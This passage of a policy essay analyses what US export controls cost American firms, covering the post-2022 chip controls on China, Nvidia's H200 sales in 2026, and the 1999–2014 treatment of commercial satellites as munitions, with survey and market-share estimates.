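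American firms had a lot to lose in China. In 2022 the country accounted for 31.4% of all chip purchases and US firms had 53.4% of its market, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. American sales to China therefore made up about a sixth of the world chip market. The report describes a worst case it calls a "death spiral", in which lost revenue reduces investment, which makes the firms less competitive and loses them more revenue. Most of those sales, though, were of ordinary chips that the controls did not cover. Even for chipmaking equipment, which the controls did target, US exports to China fell only from $6.4 billion in 2022 to $5.9 billion afterwards, according to figures cited in the report.

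### Revenue and market value

Crosignani and colleagues produced the most detailed study of what controls cost American suppliers. They collected the dates on which the Bureau of Industry and Security added Chinese companies to its lists of restricted buyers, chiefly the Entity List, and used a commercial database to identify the US firms that had been selling to those companies. They found 156 affected suppliers and 250 listing events between 2010 and 2022.

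From ten days before each announcement to 20 days after it, the suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% more than expected, with most of the drop in the first few days. The expected movement was estimated from how each supplier's shares normally moved with the market. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 together lost about $130 billion.

This figure measures what investors expected the listings to cost, and investors can be wrong. The accounts of 126 affected suppliers are better evidence. Crosignani and colleagues compared them, over the three years before and after a listing, with firms of similar size in the same industries that also exported to China but had no customers on the lists. Revenue at the affected firms fell by 8.6% relative to the others and employment by 6.6%. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its average level. Banks also lent these firms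 less, at higher interest rates and for shorter terms.

The losses went beyond the refused sales. After a listing, suppliers ended 50 to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers who were not on the lists, and formed 60 to 68% fewer new ones. The economists suggest that suppliers feared these customers would be listed next, or would pass the goods on to a listed company and leave the supplier liable. In the replacement model's terms, the cost was more than Q. The suppliers did not find substitutes for the lost customers at home or in allied countries within three years.

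The Chinese companies adapted better. They lost American suppliers but added enough Chinese ones that their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Their existing suppliers outside the United States also earned more revenue after a listing, and the increase was larger for those in countries allied with the United States. This is fairly direct evidence that the companies replaced their American suppliers, although the number of suppliers does not indicate whether the new ones' products were as good.

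The study has some limits as evidence about the current chip controls. Nearly all of its listings came before October 2022. They also restricted sales to particular companies, while the 2022 rules restrict particular products for all of China. The economists left out of the revenue and employment estimates 17 cases in which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. They report that including these cases gives similar but noisier results.

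The $130 billion is the estimated cost of more than a decade of listings, many of them aimed at the telecommunications company Huawei and its affiliates. CEPA, a Washington think tank, nonetheless cited it as the cost of "the new controls".

### Research spending

The New York Fed study offers little support for the most serious claim about cost, which is that controls deprive American firms of money for research and so destroy the lead they are supposed to protect. Affected suppliers cut jobs but did not significantly reduce capital spending, which suggests that they still saw good long-term opportunities. The study did not report results for research budgets.

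CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* is more directly relevant. It covers the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock index of US and allied chip firms, as of September 2024. The study sorted the companies by whether their executives had told investors on earnings calls that the controls affected them. It then compared each group's research spending in the two years before and after both Huawei's addition to the Entity List in May 2019 and the export control rules of October 2022.

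| Event | Companies | Change in research spending | Change in patent filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, 2019 | Affected | about +30% | +21% |
| Huawei listing, 2019 | Not affected | about +30% | +12% |
| October 2022 rules | Affected | +68% | not yet available |
| October 2022 rules | Not affected | +27% | not yet available |

No executive on the calls after the 2019 listing said the controls had reduced innovation. The study finds no substantial evidence of harm so far.

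That is a fair reading, but it does not show that the controls helped. Most of the companies affected in 2022 sold chips for AI data centres or the machines to make them, and demand for those products rose sharply at about the same time. A company that increased its research budget by 68% might have increased it by 80% if it could also have sold freely to China. The study lists this boom as one possible explanation, along with government subsidies, the firms' large market shares, and the fact that their most innovative customers and suppliers were outside China.

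The results may also look better than they should. A firm that the controls badly damaged could have dropped out of the index before September 2024, and executives have good reasons to sound confident when they talk to investors. But these problems are unlikely to hide a general collapse in research. Two years after the 2022 rules, the death spiral had not begun, at least for the biggest chip firms.

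Nvidia's later results are consistent with this. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, although it had almost no legal sales of AI chips in China. Its operating expenses, which include research, rose by 57% to $9.2 billion.

Nvidia's experience may not apply to other industries, because it lost one large market while demand in the rest of the world was growing very fast. A firm in a stagnant industry that lost a sixth of its sales could not replace them with growth elsewhere, and would probably have to cut research or accept lower profits.

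### Nvidia and Huawei in late 2026

The United States loosened its controls on AI chips in 2026, and the result shows how hard it can be to win back a market. In January it began to consider licences to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that it had kept from the country. The chips, made in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. The government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

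Few of the chips reached Chinese companies. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia still forecast no data centre revenue from China when it made its first shipments in the summer. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of its revenue. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the shipments had stopped, but did not say why or for how long. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the Chinese government had restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

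China therefore caused some of Nvidia's lost sales in 2026. If Beijing would have kept those chips out anyway, the American control did not cost Nvidia those sales or deny China the chips. But Beijing might have been less eager to keep them out if Washington had not shown over the previous four years that it could cut off the supply. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has long opposed giving up the Chinese market. In April 2026 he called doing so "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

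Huawei has taken much of the business. Its head, Eric Xu, said in the autumn that its Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though the company admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to measure. The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how many chips Huawei makes, because Nvidia's legal sales were so small. In September Huawei also moved up its schedule for new chips, with the training version of the Ascend 960 due three quarters early. At the same event it conceded that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

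Chinese companies have also obtained many Nvidia chips despite the controls. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics, where the value of servers China records as coming from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping there, because many servers pass through countries such as Malaysia. These figures include ordinary servers that anyone may export, but the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000, and only AI servers cost that much. From the public data alone, Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, several times Nvidia's licensed sales in the autumn quarter.

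In the replacement model, smuggling differs from foreign competition because the American firm still gets paid. Suppose foreign sellers replace half of the refused sales and smugglers deliver another fifth. US firms then lose 0.8Q and buyers go without 0.3Q, so each dollar of goods denied costs US firms about $2.67 in lost sales, compared with $2 without smuggling. Smuggling reduces the firms' losses, but the control also achieves less for each dollar they lose.

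### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

Several analysts argue that the controls have helped the Chinese chip industry. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* points to new factories, wider use of Chinese AI processors and a growing market share for Chinese equipment makers. It concludes that the controls limited China's access to the newest technology in the short term but made its drive for self-sufficiency more urgent and better coordinated. CEPA argues that the policy is backfiring. It relies on the New York Fed study and on research that found US controls on dual-use technology between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations.

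FDD (2025), a think tank that favors a harder line on China, replies that the controls were meant to slow China down and have done so. It cites Chinese technology founders who said that export controls held them back more than a lack of money or engineers. It argues that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek built its best-known models with Nvidia chips acquired before the controls or computers rented abroad. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* finds that the controls significantly reduced China's access to advanced equipment, but warns that American firms are losing market share and the research money that comes with it.

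China was already trying to make its own chips before 2022, and nobody can observe how fast it would have progressed without the controls. The CSIS study of research spending lists this among the open questions. American firms may have lost market share because of the controls, or because of Chinese industrial policy that would have gone ahead anyway.

Events in 2026 suggest that Chinese chips were still far from fully replacing Nvidia's. If Huawei's chips had been as good and as plentiful as Nvidia's, Beijing would not have needed to restrict imports of the H200, and Chinese companies would have had little reason to smuggle servers at $400,000 each. The controls had therefore probably slowed China's AI developers more than the growth of Chinese chipmaking had helped them. That could change within a few years if Huawei keeps to its faster schedule and finds the factory capacity to mass-produce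 its chips.

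## How commercial satellites became munitions in 1999

The chip controls are four years old and still changing, so it is too early to know their full effect. The controls on commercial satellites are a more complete case. They lasted from March 1999 to November 2014, long enough for foreign manufacturers to respond and for Congress to change its mind.

### State and Commerce before 1999

Until 1992 the State Department licensed every American communications satellite as a munition. No other country did this, according to The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy*. CoCom classed the satellites as dual-use goods, but the United States could use its veto there to hold its allies to its stricter view, as Burris (2010) points out in *Tilting at windmills?*. When CoCom closed in 1994, the United States lost that veto, and its stricter treatment of satellites became a unilateral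 control.

China entered the commercial launch business because the United States was short of rockets. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the government stopped using shuttles to launch commercial satellites, and it had already been phasing out the older rockets that could have replaced them. In 1988 President Reagan agreed to let China launch American-built satellites. Congress suspended satellite exports to China in 1990, after the killings around Tiananmen Square, but the President could waive the suspension for a particular satellite, and both George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton did so.

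Satellite makers wanted the Commerce Department to license their exports because Commerce was faster and more predictable. They got part of this in October 1992, when the State Department gave up control over purely commercial communications satellites but kept it for any with one of nine militarily sensitive features, such as encryption, resistance to jamming, or links to other satellites. Few exports qualified for the easier treatment, and Commerce licensed only three from 1993 to 1996, according to *Shifts in U.S. Export Controls Force Changes Upon Commercial Satellite Manufacturers* (Lihani, 1999).

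In 1995 a working group set up by the State Department recommended shortening the list of sensitive features but opposed moving the remaining satellites to Commerce. Commerce appealed to President Clinton, who ordered the move in March 1996. By the end of that year, a company could export a complete communications satellite under a single Commerce licence, even if some of its components used military technology. The State Department still controlled rockets, detailed satellite design data, and any technical help to a foreign launch company, including help investigating a failed launch.

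### Three failed launches

Between December 1992 and February 1996, three Chinese Long March rockets failed while carrying American-built satellites. Hughes made the first two satellites and Loral the third. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate what the two companies had told China about the failures. Its findings are known as the Cox Report.

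Hughes concluded that the fairing, the shell that protects a satellite at the top of the rocket, had failed in both 1992 and 1995. Hughes gave Chinese engineers the information they needed to strengthen the fairing and helped them correct their models of the stresses of flight. According to the Cox Report, Hughes knew that the fairing was part of the rocket and that discussing improvements to it required a State Department licence, which the company did not have.

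The company said that a Defense Department monitor had cleared its disclosures after the first failure. The monitor doubted this, and had no power to extend the licence anyway. After the second failure, a Commerce official approved the release of the data without consulting the State or Defense Departments, assuming that the fairing was part of the satellite. The official later acknowledged that this was a mistake.

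The third rocket crashed into a hillside 22 seconds after launch on 15 February 1996, destroying Loral's Intelsat 708 satellite and a nearby village. China blamed a broken wire in the guidance system. Insurers wanted an independent review before they would cover more launches, so the Chinese launch company asked a Loral executive, Wah Lim, to lead one. Lim's committee, which included engineers from Loral, Hughes and European companies, met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing without a licence or a government monitor. In May the committee sent its report to China before any American official had reviewed it.

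Loral admitted breaking company policy by sending the report before consulting the State Department, but denied that it had helped China fix the rocket. In a 1998 statement summarized in the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology last updated in 2003, the company said the Chinese had traced the fault to a bad solder joint themselves and that the committee had done no tests of its own. However, the committee had told the Chinese that the fault might be elsewhere in the guidance unit. They tested its suggestions, dropped their original explanation and settled on one of the places it had named, so the review probably helped them.

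Loral agreed in 2002 to pay $20 million to settle the case. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million in 2003.

### The security case

China built its Long March rockets from the same boosters as its intercontinental missiles, so advice that made the rockets more reliable could do the same for the missiles. American satellite makers had strong reasons to give such advice because they wanted their satellites to reach orbit and needed insurance for the next launch. The Cox committee concluded that the government could not rely on companies to police themselves when they had urgent business at stake. In *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522*, Congress declared that business interests "must not be placed above United States national security interests".

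The satellites were also at risk while in China. The committee found that private guards at the launch sites had slept on duty or come to work drunk. It judged that Chinese engineers could learn something useful from a satellite if they had two hours alone with it.

How much China gained is uncertain. US agencies agreed that Hughes's advice could improve the reliability of Chinese missiles but not their range or accuracy, and the missiles China then had in service did not use fairings. Loral's review dealt with guidance, a more sensitive subject, but a US interagency team was most concerned that Chinese engineers had learned how Western engineers diagnose a failure, a skill they could use on any missile. After the 1996 failures, China reported 28 successful launches in a row. American advice may have contributed to that record, but China's own engineers were also working on the problems.

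This is a good argument for controlling technical advice about rockets, but it does less to justify treating satellites as munitions. The State Department had never given up control of rocket technology, and it had licensed two of the three satellites. Hughes and Loral needed State's permission to give their advice, whichever department licensed the satellite. The strongest evidence for the move is the 1995 mistake, when a Commerce official approved something that only State had the authority to approve. If one department had been in charge of both satellites and rockets, Hughes could not have gone to a second one for approval.

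Politics also played a part. In April 1998 The New York Times reported that the Justice Department was investigating Loral and Hughes, and that Clinton had approved another Loral satellite for launch in China during the investigation. Loral's chairman was the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. Republicans in Congress accused the administration of being soft on China.

### The 1999 transfer

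Clinton signed the Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act on 17 October 1998, before the Cox Report was finished, though many accounts treat the Act as a response to it. The Cox committee approved its classified report that December and released a public version in May 1999. The Act moved all satellites and related items on the Commerce Control List to the US Munitions List, effective 15 March 1999, and took away the President's power to move them back. Satellite makers could not use the foreign availability test either, so they could get their products decontrolled only through a new law.

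The State Department's *Amendments to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1999) put the Act into effect. The amended rules covered every spacecraft except the International Space Station, along with ground control stations, satellite fuel, test equipment, and all parts specifically designed or modified for spacecraft. John Holum, the department's senior adviser for arms control, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the department "neither sought nor welcomed" responsibility for these controls, according to the hearing record, *Oversight of Satellite Export Controls* (2001).

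### A satellite sale under the new rules

Suppose in late 1999 an American company wants to sell a $150 million communications satellite to a Brazilian operator that plans to launch it from Kazakhstan on a Russian rocket. The company must first be registered with the State Department, and so must its American suppliers of specialized satellite parts.

The company then needs State's approval before the operator can visit the factory or receive a proposal containing technical data, though for several years many suppliers had needed no licence for such things. For longer discussions, it needs a technical assistance agreement, in which the parties promise not to pass the data on to anyone else. It also needs this agreement before giving technical help, even if its engineers will use only public information.

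As with deemed exports, the company also needs permission to share controlled data with foreign engineers at its American factory, whether it employs them or the Brazilian operator sent them. Under the Commerce rules, the original export licence had covered such exchanges about the satellite, according to Hoffner's *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (2020).

The company also needs a licence to export the satellite itself. In the first six months of the new system, satellite licences that needed review by several agencies took 70 working days on average, and those that State could decide alone took 18. Over the next eight months the averages fell to 50 and 17. This was faster than the industry had predicted, and faster than Lihani's 1999 description of licensing that had "slowed to a crawl" suggests. But Holum acknowledged that even a quick decision was a new delay for a supplier that had previously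 needed no licence. He also thought the delays might have made European buyers more inclined to favor European suppliers, for example by giving American firms less time to bid.

The State Department must notify Congress before it licenses the export of a satellite that costs more than $50 million. Notification took between 20 and 36 working days for five large satellite exports that Holum described.

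For the launch, the Defense Department must also approve a plan for preventing the transfer of technology, and the National Security Agency must approve another for encryption. The company has to tell the Defense Department in advance about every meeting with the foreign parties to the export, and certify within 30 days after the launch that it has done so. Defense monitors oversee the technical discussions, the preparation of the satellite and the launch, at the company's expense.

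The company also needs separate approval to send technical data to an insurer, because none of the usual exemptions apply. If the launch fails, it needs permission to include American technical data in a claim to a foreign insurer, and another approval before its engineers can help investigate the failure. Lihani, a lawyer, advised companies to apply for the investigation approval at least six months before launch.

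The Act did not require monitors or technology control plans for launches in, or by nationals of, NATO countries and eight other allies, including Japan, Australia and Israel. The buyer's nationality did not matter, so a Brazilian operator could avoid the mandatory monitors by choosing a French rocket, but a British operator using a Russian rocket could not. The State Department could still impose the same controls on allied launches, and a sale to an ally still needed the ordinary licences.

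In July 2000 the department made exports to allies easier. A company could get a four-year licence for repeated shipments of parts and data to approved foreign firms working on approved satellite projects. It could send in most of the paperwork up to 15 days after shipping, and the foreign firms could pass most of the parts to one another within the allied countries without further approval. None of this applied if the satellite was going to Russia or China for launch.

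Fifteen days before any export of missile technology to China, the President had to certify to Congress that the export would not harm the American launch industry or measurably improve Chinese rockets. Each waiver of the Tiananmen sanctions for a satellite launch also needed a detailed justification, including an estimate of the jobs at stake in each American state. As of October 2003, no President had issued a new waiver since Clinton's for Loral in February 1998.

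### ITAR-free satellites

The new rules also affected satellites built in Europe. An American part on the Munitions List remains under State Department control after a foreign company installs it in its own product. A French satellite with one such part therefore needs American permission to go to a third country, even if everything else is French. Lawyers call this the "see-through rule", because regulators look through the finished product to the parts inside. The Commerce Department's rules are generally looser, and for many products they apply only if American content exceeds a set share of the product's value.

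A European satellite manufacturer that wanted to use cheap Chinese rockets thus had a reason to avoid American parts. In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, meaning one with no parts subject to the US munitions rules. A Chinese rocket launched the first on 12 April 2005. Thales Alenia Space, which took over Alcatel's satellite business, continued to sell them. American officials who wanted looser controls often cited these satellites. In 2010 the Secretary of Defense, Robert Gates, complained that European firms were using freedom from American controls to attract customers, scientists and engineers.

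The satellites contained more American parts than their buyers believed. A State Department investigation found that the Spacebus 4000, the most profitable model in the line, had contained controlled US components all along. Several American suppliers had sold parts to Thales without the necessary licences, and one of them, Aeroflex of New York, later paid a fine. By 2013 Thales had dropped its ITAR-free satellites, and Hoffner concludes that hardly any were on sale when the United States changed its rules the following year.

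Hoffner considers ITAR-free satellites a weak argument for reform. The Spacebus case supports this view in one respect, since Europe's leading manufacturer had not managed to replace every American part. But the case also shows that the control was not working as intended. Customers were willing to buy a satellite because it supposedly had no American parts, and some American parts makers kept their European business only by breaking the law. The rule was also hard to enforce because it covered even minor components, so the government had to know what was inside satellites built abroad.

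### The return to Commerce in 2014

Congress began to reconsider in 2009, when it asked the Defense and State Departments to assess the risks of taking satellites off the Munitions List. The departments reported in April 2012 that some satellites did not contain technology unique to the United States and were not critical to national security. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2013 then restored the President's power to decide which satellites belonged on the list.

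Control of most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department on 10 November 2014. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2014) released communications satellites without classified components, remote sensing satellites below certain performance limits, and many related parts. It kept more capable satellites on the Munitions List even if they were for commercial use. The State Department said it based control on what a satellite could do because this protected important technology better than a rule based on intended use.

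American companies still needed the State Department's permission to help fit a satellite to a rocket or investigate a failed launch, the kind of help that had caused the trouble in the 1990s. This requirement applied regardless of which department licensed the satellite or which country had built it, and it matched the original security problem more closely than the 1999 Act had.

For most buyers, the reform also meant that a single American component on the Munitions List no longer brought a whole satellite under munitions controls. If the satellite itself was not on the list, it stayed under Commerce's control.

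The reform removed many obstacles to trade with allies, but Congress insisted that the embargo on China remain. Commerce therefore put the satellites and their parts in a new group of entries that kept the old ban on sales to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official who oversaw the reform, said in 2016 that no American content could go to China, "regardless of significance", even inside a foreign-made product. Launching from China had been the original reason for building ITAR-free satellites, and a European company that wanted to do so still had to build its satellite without American parts.

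### Changes since 2024

The next large revision came in October 2024, after a review that the White House had ordered in 2018, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *First Significant Changes in Over a Decade to US Export Controls*. The Commerce Department (2024) exempted Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom from its worldwide licence requirement for certain spacecraft and related items. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a second rule removed licence requirements for exporting certain spacecraft components to more than 40 allies and partners, and eased licensing of the least sensitive parts for most destinations. The bureau and the State Department also proposed moving more space items from the Munitions List to Commerce's control.

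But the second rule added licence requirements for some space equipment going to China, Russia or Venezuela, according to another law firm, Cassidy Levy Kent, in *BIS, DDTC Issue New Rules for Space-Related Export Controls* (2024).

Officials were still revising the rules in 2026. On 15 June, the White House office that reviews regulations received a follow-up to the second rule (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends Space-Related Export Controls IFR to OMB*, 2026). In August, the White House issued a new space transportation policy that set a target of more than 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030. The policy left Canada's status under the export controls unresolved until mid-December, according to Boucher's *U.S. space transportation policy leaves Canada's export status open* (2026).

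## How much business the satellite controls cost

American manufacturers lost market share after commercial satellites moved to the Munitions List in March 1999. Critics and defenders of the export rules both accept this, but they disagree about how large the loss was and how much of it the rules caused.

### The fall in market share

Most international satellite trade is in geostationary communications satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. American firms won 75% of the world's commercial orders for these satellites from 1995 to 1999, but only 38% in the first seven months of 2000, according to *Common Ground*, a column in the trade magazine Via Satellite by Clayton Mowry, who headed the Satellite Industry Association.

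The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), by a team from the Air Force and the Commerce Department, used the association's revenue figures. It found that American firms' share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues, 2008), an Institute for Defense Analyses report for the Defense Department, found a much smaller fall, from 68% to 58%. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reported a fall from 83% to 50%. The steepest drop cited in the reform debate was from about 70% to under 30% by 2008.

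| What the share measures | Earlier period | Later period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all satellites, including government ones, in the year of launch | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Number of commercial communications satellites launched, all orbits | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Number of commercial geostationary communications satellites launched | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
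| Value of commercial geostationary satellites launched | 68% (1995–99) | 58% (2000–06) | Van Atta and colleagues |
| Orders for commercial geostationary satellites | 75% (1995–99) | 38% (January–July 2000) | Mowry |
| Commercial satellite manufacturing, not further defined | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (after 1999) | The Space Review |
| Claim in the reform debate, not further defined | about 70% | under 30% (2008) | Advocates of reform |

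### Why the figures differ

Timing explains some of the difference. The Satellite Industry Association records revenue in the year a satellite is launched, which according to The Space Review is 20 to 30 months after the customer signs the contract. A satellite ordered in early 1999 might not show up as revenue until 2001. Mowry's figures are better in this respect because orders respond to a rule change much sooner. But seven months is a short period in a business with so few customers, where a handful of contracts can change the share a lot. Van Atta and colleagues found that American firms had 37% of the geostationary market in 2005 and 75% in 2006, measured by the value of the satellites launched, though nobody thinks the export rules changed that much in a year. A bad year probably also explains part of the claimed fall to under 30% by 2008, since none of the averages over several years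 is nearly that low.

The figures also cover different satellites. In the late 1990s American manufacturers built dozens of small satellites for Iridium and Globalstar, two American telephone networks in low orbit. These raised the US share of launches while the networks were being built, and the share dropped once the networks were finished, even though no foreign customer had switched to a non-American supplier. The US share of commercial communications satellites fell by 19 percentage points if these satellites are included and by 10 if they are not.

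Government satellites distort the revenue figures in a similar way. The Pentagon's purchases from American firms do not depend on export rules, but they count toward the US share of revenue. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market*, American manufacturers earned $5.6 billion from satellites in 2010, of which only $3.4 billion was commercial. Official statistics do not separate government from commercial sales, because they group satellites with broadcasting and telecommunications equipment on the ground. Researchers therefore rely on the industry's own figures or build their own launch databases.

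American firms' share of commercial geostationary satellites is probably the best measure of how they did with foreign customers. The Air Force team counted launches from a government database, while Van Atta and colleagues built their own database and estimated the value of each satellite. Both found that the American share fell by ten percentage points.

Only some of those ten points came after the rules changed. The Air Force team treated 1999 to 2001 as a transition, because satellites launched in those years could have been ordered before or after the transfer. The US share of geostationary launches was 72% before the transition, 66% during it and 62% afterwards. Satellites were launched 20 to 30 months after they were ordered, so customers had ordered most of the transition satellites before March 1999. The new rules therefore cannot explain most of the first six points, unless buyers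 anticipated the change. About four points remain that fit the timing well.

### What exporters said they had lost

The Commerce Department asked exporters what value of sales they lost each year because of the licensing process, since market share does not show why a customer bought from someone else. In February 2007 it sent a mandatory questionnaire to 274 space companies and business units, and 202 replied. For State Department licences, the losses they reported added up to $712 million in 2003, $502 million in 2004, $628 million in 2005 and $511 million in 2006, or $2.35 billion in all.

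Asked the same question about Commerce Department licences, the companies reported losing less than $1 million over the four years. They sold far less under those licences, but their reported losses were also smaller as a share of sales, at 0.3% compared with about 18% under State licences. The comparison is useful because the same firms dealt with both departments, but it is imperfect because the products were different and the State Department handled the more sensitive ones.

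The State Department refused only about 1% of the companies' applications, 67 in four years. Most of the reported losses came from delay. The average wait for a technical assistance agreement, which companies needed for detailed talks with foreign customers, rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 days in 2006.

The $2.35 billion was about 1% of the American space industry's revenue, most of which came from domestic customers. But it was about 17% of the industry's foreign sales, Hoffner calculates.

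The second, much larger survey was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014). Between June 2012 and April 2013, 3,780 companies, universities and other organizations filled in its questionnaire. Of these, 995 had used the export control system for space products or services, and 35% of the 995 said they had lost sales opportunities to foreign competitors because of the rules. Each organization that reported losses chose a dollar range for them for 2009 to 2012. The bureau added up the bottoms of the ranges to get $988 million and the tops to get $2 billion.

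Most of the losses were small. The bureau counted 226 organizations that lost less than $2 million each over the four years. Two others reported losing more than $100 million each, so their answers make up at least a fifth of the lower total.

The two surveys are too different to show that the losses had shrunk. The 2007 survey covered sales lost to the licensing process, while the 2012 survey covered opportunities lost to foreign competitors under both departments' rules and had a much wider group of respondents.

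### How far to trust the exporters

An exporter knows when a customer has complained about licences and often knows who got the contract, but it is less likely to know whether it would have won without the controls. The 2007 questionnaire asked for the licence number, the customer, the value of the sale, whether a competitor had a comparable product, and who won, so companies had to connect at least some of their losses to real deals. But the Commerce Department also accepted estimates, and the companies knew that their answers might help get the rules changed.

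The reasons customers give for buying elsewhere can also be unreliable, since it is easier to tell a salesman that his government is the problem than that his price is too high. Arabsat, a satellite operator owned by Arab states, said it bought elsewhere because of the American rules. The Space Review counts this as a loss and describes Lockheed Martin as Arabsat's traditional supplier. But Van Atta and colleagues checked Arabsat's earlier purchases and found that it had never bought an American satellite.

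There may also be some double counting. If Boeing and Lockheed Martin both bid for a satellite and a French firm won, each could report the satellite's full value as a lost sale. The supplier that would have sold them the batteries could also report the value of those batteries.

The surveys also miss contracts that American firms never heard about. In 2011 an executive at the European manufacturer Astrium told Satellite Today that some buyers might not invite American companies to bid, for fear that the US government would refuse the export. The 2007 total also leaves out business that companies chose not to pursue. In the later survey, 336 organizations said they had avoided exporting space products because of the munitions rules. One large company turned down a Canadian satellite supplier's order for magnets. The supplier had said the magnets were not controlled, but the company found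 the rules too hard to interpret and decided not to risk it.

Small suppliers were more likely to give up in this way because compliance cost them more relative to their foreign sales. Between 2003 and 2006, the companies at the bottom of the supply chain spent 6 to 8% of their foreign sales on it, while the big manufacturers spent about 1%. But the small suppliers' foreign sales were only $123 million in 2006, compared with $2.8 billion for the big manufacturers, so even heavy losses among small suppliers would add little to the total.

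### Two larger estimates

The Space Review estimated in 2006 that American manufacturers had lost $2.5 billion to $6 billion of business since 1999. Chinese operators' orders for more than six satellites from European and Israeli firms accounted for $1.5 billion to $3 billion of this. The rest was three to six contracts in other countries that, according to satellite executives, American firms had not bid for because they expected trouble with the licences.

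The number of satellites is plausible, but the prices look too high. The essay gives the cost of an average satellite as $200 million to $500 million, but this includes launch and insurance, which are not revenue for the manufacturer. Van Atta and colleagues assumed $200 million for a geostationary satellite when they could not find the contract price. At that price, nine to 12 satellites would cost $1.8 billion to $2.4 billion, or roughly $260 million to $340 million a year. This still assumes that American firms would have won every contract. Losing the Chinese orders was hardly an unintended cost, since the purpose of the policy was to keep American satellite technology from China.

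The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, estimated the loss at $21 billion for 1999 to 2009, or about $1.9 billion a year. That is more than three times the annual figure from the 2007 survey.

One gets a number close to this by attributing the entire decline in revenue to the export rules. American manufacturers averaged $6.6 billion a year in revenue in 1996–98, $5.5 billion in 1999–2001 and $4.2 billion in 2002–06. If revenue had stayed at $6.6 billion, they would have earned about $15 billion more by the end of 2006, and about $22 billion more by the end of 2009 if the shortfall had continued at the same rate. But this method also counts revenue lost to the end of the low-orbit construction boom, to any fall in government launches, and to European firms that won business on merit. Frank Slazer, the association's vice president for space systems, told Satellite Today in 2011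 that the effect of the rules on market share was "hard to prove".

| Estimate | Period | Total loss | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of 202 companies and business units | 2003–06 | $2.35bn | $588m |
| Survey with 995 users of export controls | 2009–12 | $988m–$2bn | $247m–$500m |
| The Space Review, at its own prices | 1999–2005 | $2.5bn–$6bn | $360m–$860m |
| The Space Review, at $200 million a satellite | 1999–2005 | $1.8bn–$2.4bn | $260m–$340m |
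| Aerospace Industries Association | 1999–2009 | $21bn | $1.9bn |

### Hoffner's objections

Hoffner argues that most accounts of the damage stop too early. They usually end in 2008 or before, when the US share was low. The share was recovering by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, higher than in 1996–98. Commercial satellites were still on the Munitions List in 2013, and customers had ordered the ones launched that year under the munitions rules. William Reinsch, who had once run export controls at the Commerce Department, was wrong when he told Satellite Today in 2011 that the market share was "permanently lost".

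The recovery does not show that the rules were harmless. The 69% is for a single year and comes from the association's revenue figures, which include government satellites. In 2011 the consulting firm Futron put the US share at just above 50%. Hoffner acknowledges that American companies might have done better under looser rules. In the survey covering 2009 to 2012, when the share was supposedly recovering, hundreds of exporters still reported losing sales.

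He also objects to using the years before 1999 as a baseline. Because revenue lags behind orders, many of the satellites counted in the 63% share for 1996–98 had been ordered in the early 1990s, when the State Department still licensed most of them as munitions. If American firms could dominate the market under those rules, it is hard to see why returning to them would have been so damaging.

A good answer to this is that the competition had changed. Van Atta and colleagues found that by 1998 the two big European manufacturers were offering satellites comparable to the American ones in size, power and capacity. A slow licence matters much less when the customer has no other supplier. In the replacement model, the same control had become more expensive because foreign sellers could now replace more of the lost sales. The experience of the early 1990s therefore does not prove that munitions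 rules cost little in 2002. But it does mean that a simple comparison of revenue before and after 1999 does not compare free trade with control.

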